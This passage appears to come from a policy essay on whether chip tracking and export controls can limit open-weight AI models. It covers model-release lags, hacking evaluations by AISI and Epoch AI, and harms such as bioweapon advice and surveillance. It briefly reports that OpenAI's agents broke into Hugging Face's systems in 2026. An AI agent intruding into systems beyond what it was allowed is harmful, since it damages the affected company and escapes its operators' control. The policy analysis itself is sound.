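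Adapting a model can also take very little hardware. Retraining every weight needs several times as much memory as running the model, but people often train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters per token, so training an add-on on ten million tokens of text would take at most 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about seven minutes on eight H100s. The draft treaty's limit for retraining existing models is 30,000 times that many operations.

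### Limiting who can train the next model

Chip tracking could still affect which models become public in future, because a model must be trained before it can be released. If a monitoring body knows who has thousands of chips, governments can deny chips to some developers or forbid certain training runs. Fewer developers could then train a leading model, so fewer could release one. Tracking would have this indirect effect only if governments also imposed such restrictions.

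The November 2026 US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies is an early test. Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that the interval could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* relays a report that Moonshot has already given up a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Z.ai had hoped to finish its three-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but now may not release it until 2027.

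This supports the indirect argument only weakly so far, because the sources are anonymous, the rule is a few weeks old, and Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast. Better defences against distillation also explain part of Z.ai's delay. Moonshot is trying to rent chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

Limits that constrain the leading AI developers may also be too loose to constrain those that follow them. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took less than a tenth of GPT-5's training compute. The largest cluster of H100s that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence could complete K2.5's training run in about three months.

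Even a strict limit would have an obvious weakness, which is that one permitted developer could publish its model for everyone. Suppose ten developers can train a dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If chip controls cut the number of developers to three, the chance falls to 27%. That reduction would be worthwhile, but it disappears if one of the three has already decided to publish. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, and American export controls were not designed to stop it from training Ergo or giving it away.

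The objection therefore holds for chip controls used alone. They could work better with a rule on releases. For example, developers could have to agree to safety tests before publication in return for permission to do a large training run. Such a rule would be easier to enforce with fewer developers, but it would have to hold every year, and a single release could still undo it. Developers without permission for a large run could even distil the published model.

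### How far open models trail closed ones

If chip controls can only delay a capability's release, it matters how long the public already has to wait. Researchers usually measure this lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score.

Epoch AI does this with its index of general ability, and Raschka with an index from Artificial Analysis. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, has its own combined measure, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Two other studies cover only hacking: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI.

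| Measured by | Date | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Leading models | General | 3 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Leading models | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
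| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The longer test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of this kind, and nobody was defending the simulated networks.

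AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. Barry's later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because Epoch AI uses different tests.

A single model's lag can vary widely from one ability to another. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it beat the leading American models at designing the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Raschka puts it 95 days behind in general ability. But it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on hacking in joint tests by AISI and CAISI, The Decoder reported. An average over many abilities is therefore a poor guide to a particular danger.

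All these figures start from a closed model's public release. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models could be further behind what companies have internally.

Models that trail the leading ones can still be very useful to both businesses and criminals. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success.

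### Why the lag may change

The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. If nobody published a better one, by July 2027 it would be about ten months behind. Tom's Hardware suggests that chip controls and defences against distillation could increase the lag of Chinese models to nine months, but doesn't explain the figure. Developers may also stop publishing their best work, as Alibaba did with Qwen 4.

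On the other hand, American companies have plenty of chips and could publish stronger models. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind when it came out, so Amazon would have to improve a lot to take the lead among open models. Better designs could also help companies that are short of chips. Z.ai says GLM-5.4, which it built on a 750-billion-parameter model, matches models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, developers can get the same ability from a model that fits in a single server.

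### What defenders can do in the meantime

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Companies can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their software before open models can find them. If a closed model turns out to help with biological weapons, regulators may have several months before open models can do the same. They can use that time to agree on tests for open models and tighten checks on who can order dangerous DNA.

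Four to seven months is enough time to patch a web browser, but not to replace old equipment in every hospital. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who says ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week while hospitals can't.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the weakness was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for six versions of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per version. Software makers therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it on users' machines. Shortening it can matter more than whether open models are four months behind or seven.

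Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026.

### Harms that need many chips and harms that need one copy

How much chip tracking can do about a harmful use depends on how many chips the use requires:

| Harm | Hardware needed | What chip tracking can do |
|---|---|---|
| A rival state trains a new leading model | Thousands of chips for months | Reveal missing chips, and support limits on who can buy them |
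| A government has a large model read a whole population's messages | Thousands of chips, all the time | Reveal missing chips, but not what declared chips are doing |
| A gang attacks one company's network | One server, or a few days' rental | Very little |
| Someone asks for help in making a biological weapon | One server or less | Almost nothing once the model is public |
| Someone makes sexual images of children | A gaming card | Nothing |

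The number of chips needed for the second row can fall as small models improve. Suppose a government wants to read the messages of 100 million people, each of whom writes 5,000 tokens a day. On the earlier assumptions, this would take about 5,700 H100s with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only about 350 with a model that used three billion parameters per token. The smaller model would understand less, but it might be good enough to pick out critics of the government.

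Hacking takes far less computing power. AISI estimates that a full attempt at its simulated network attack with V4-Pro would cost $1.19 at DeepSeek's advertised prices, though V4-Pro didn't complete the attack. Epoch AI puts the cost of each Firefox attack at $1,000, which would rent a server of eight H100s for about two days at $2.50 an hour per chip. A cloud company that checked its customers might notice a known criminal, but the size of the order would not look suspicious.

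Giving advice on biological weapons takes even less computing power, since a useful answer might be only a few pages long. The danger depends on whether the model can give useful instructions and whether the user can carry them out. Chip controls can limit what the model can do only by delaying or preventing its training. After release, governments would have to concentrate on the materials and equipment the user still needs.
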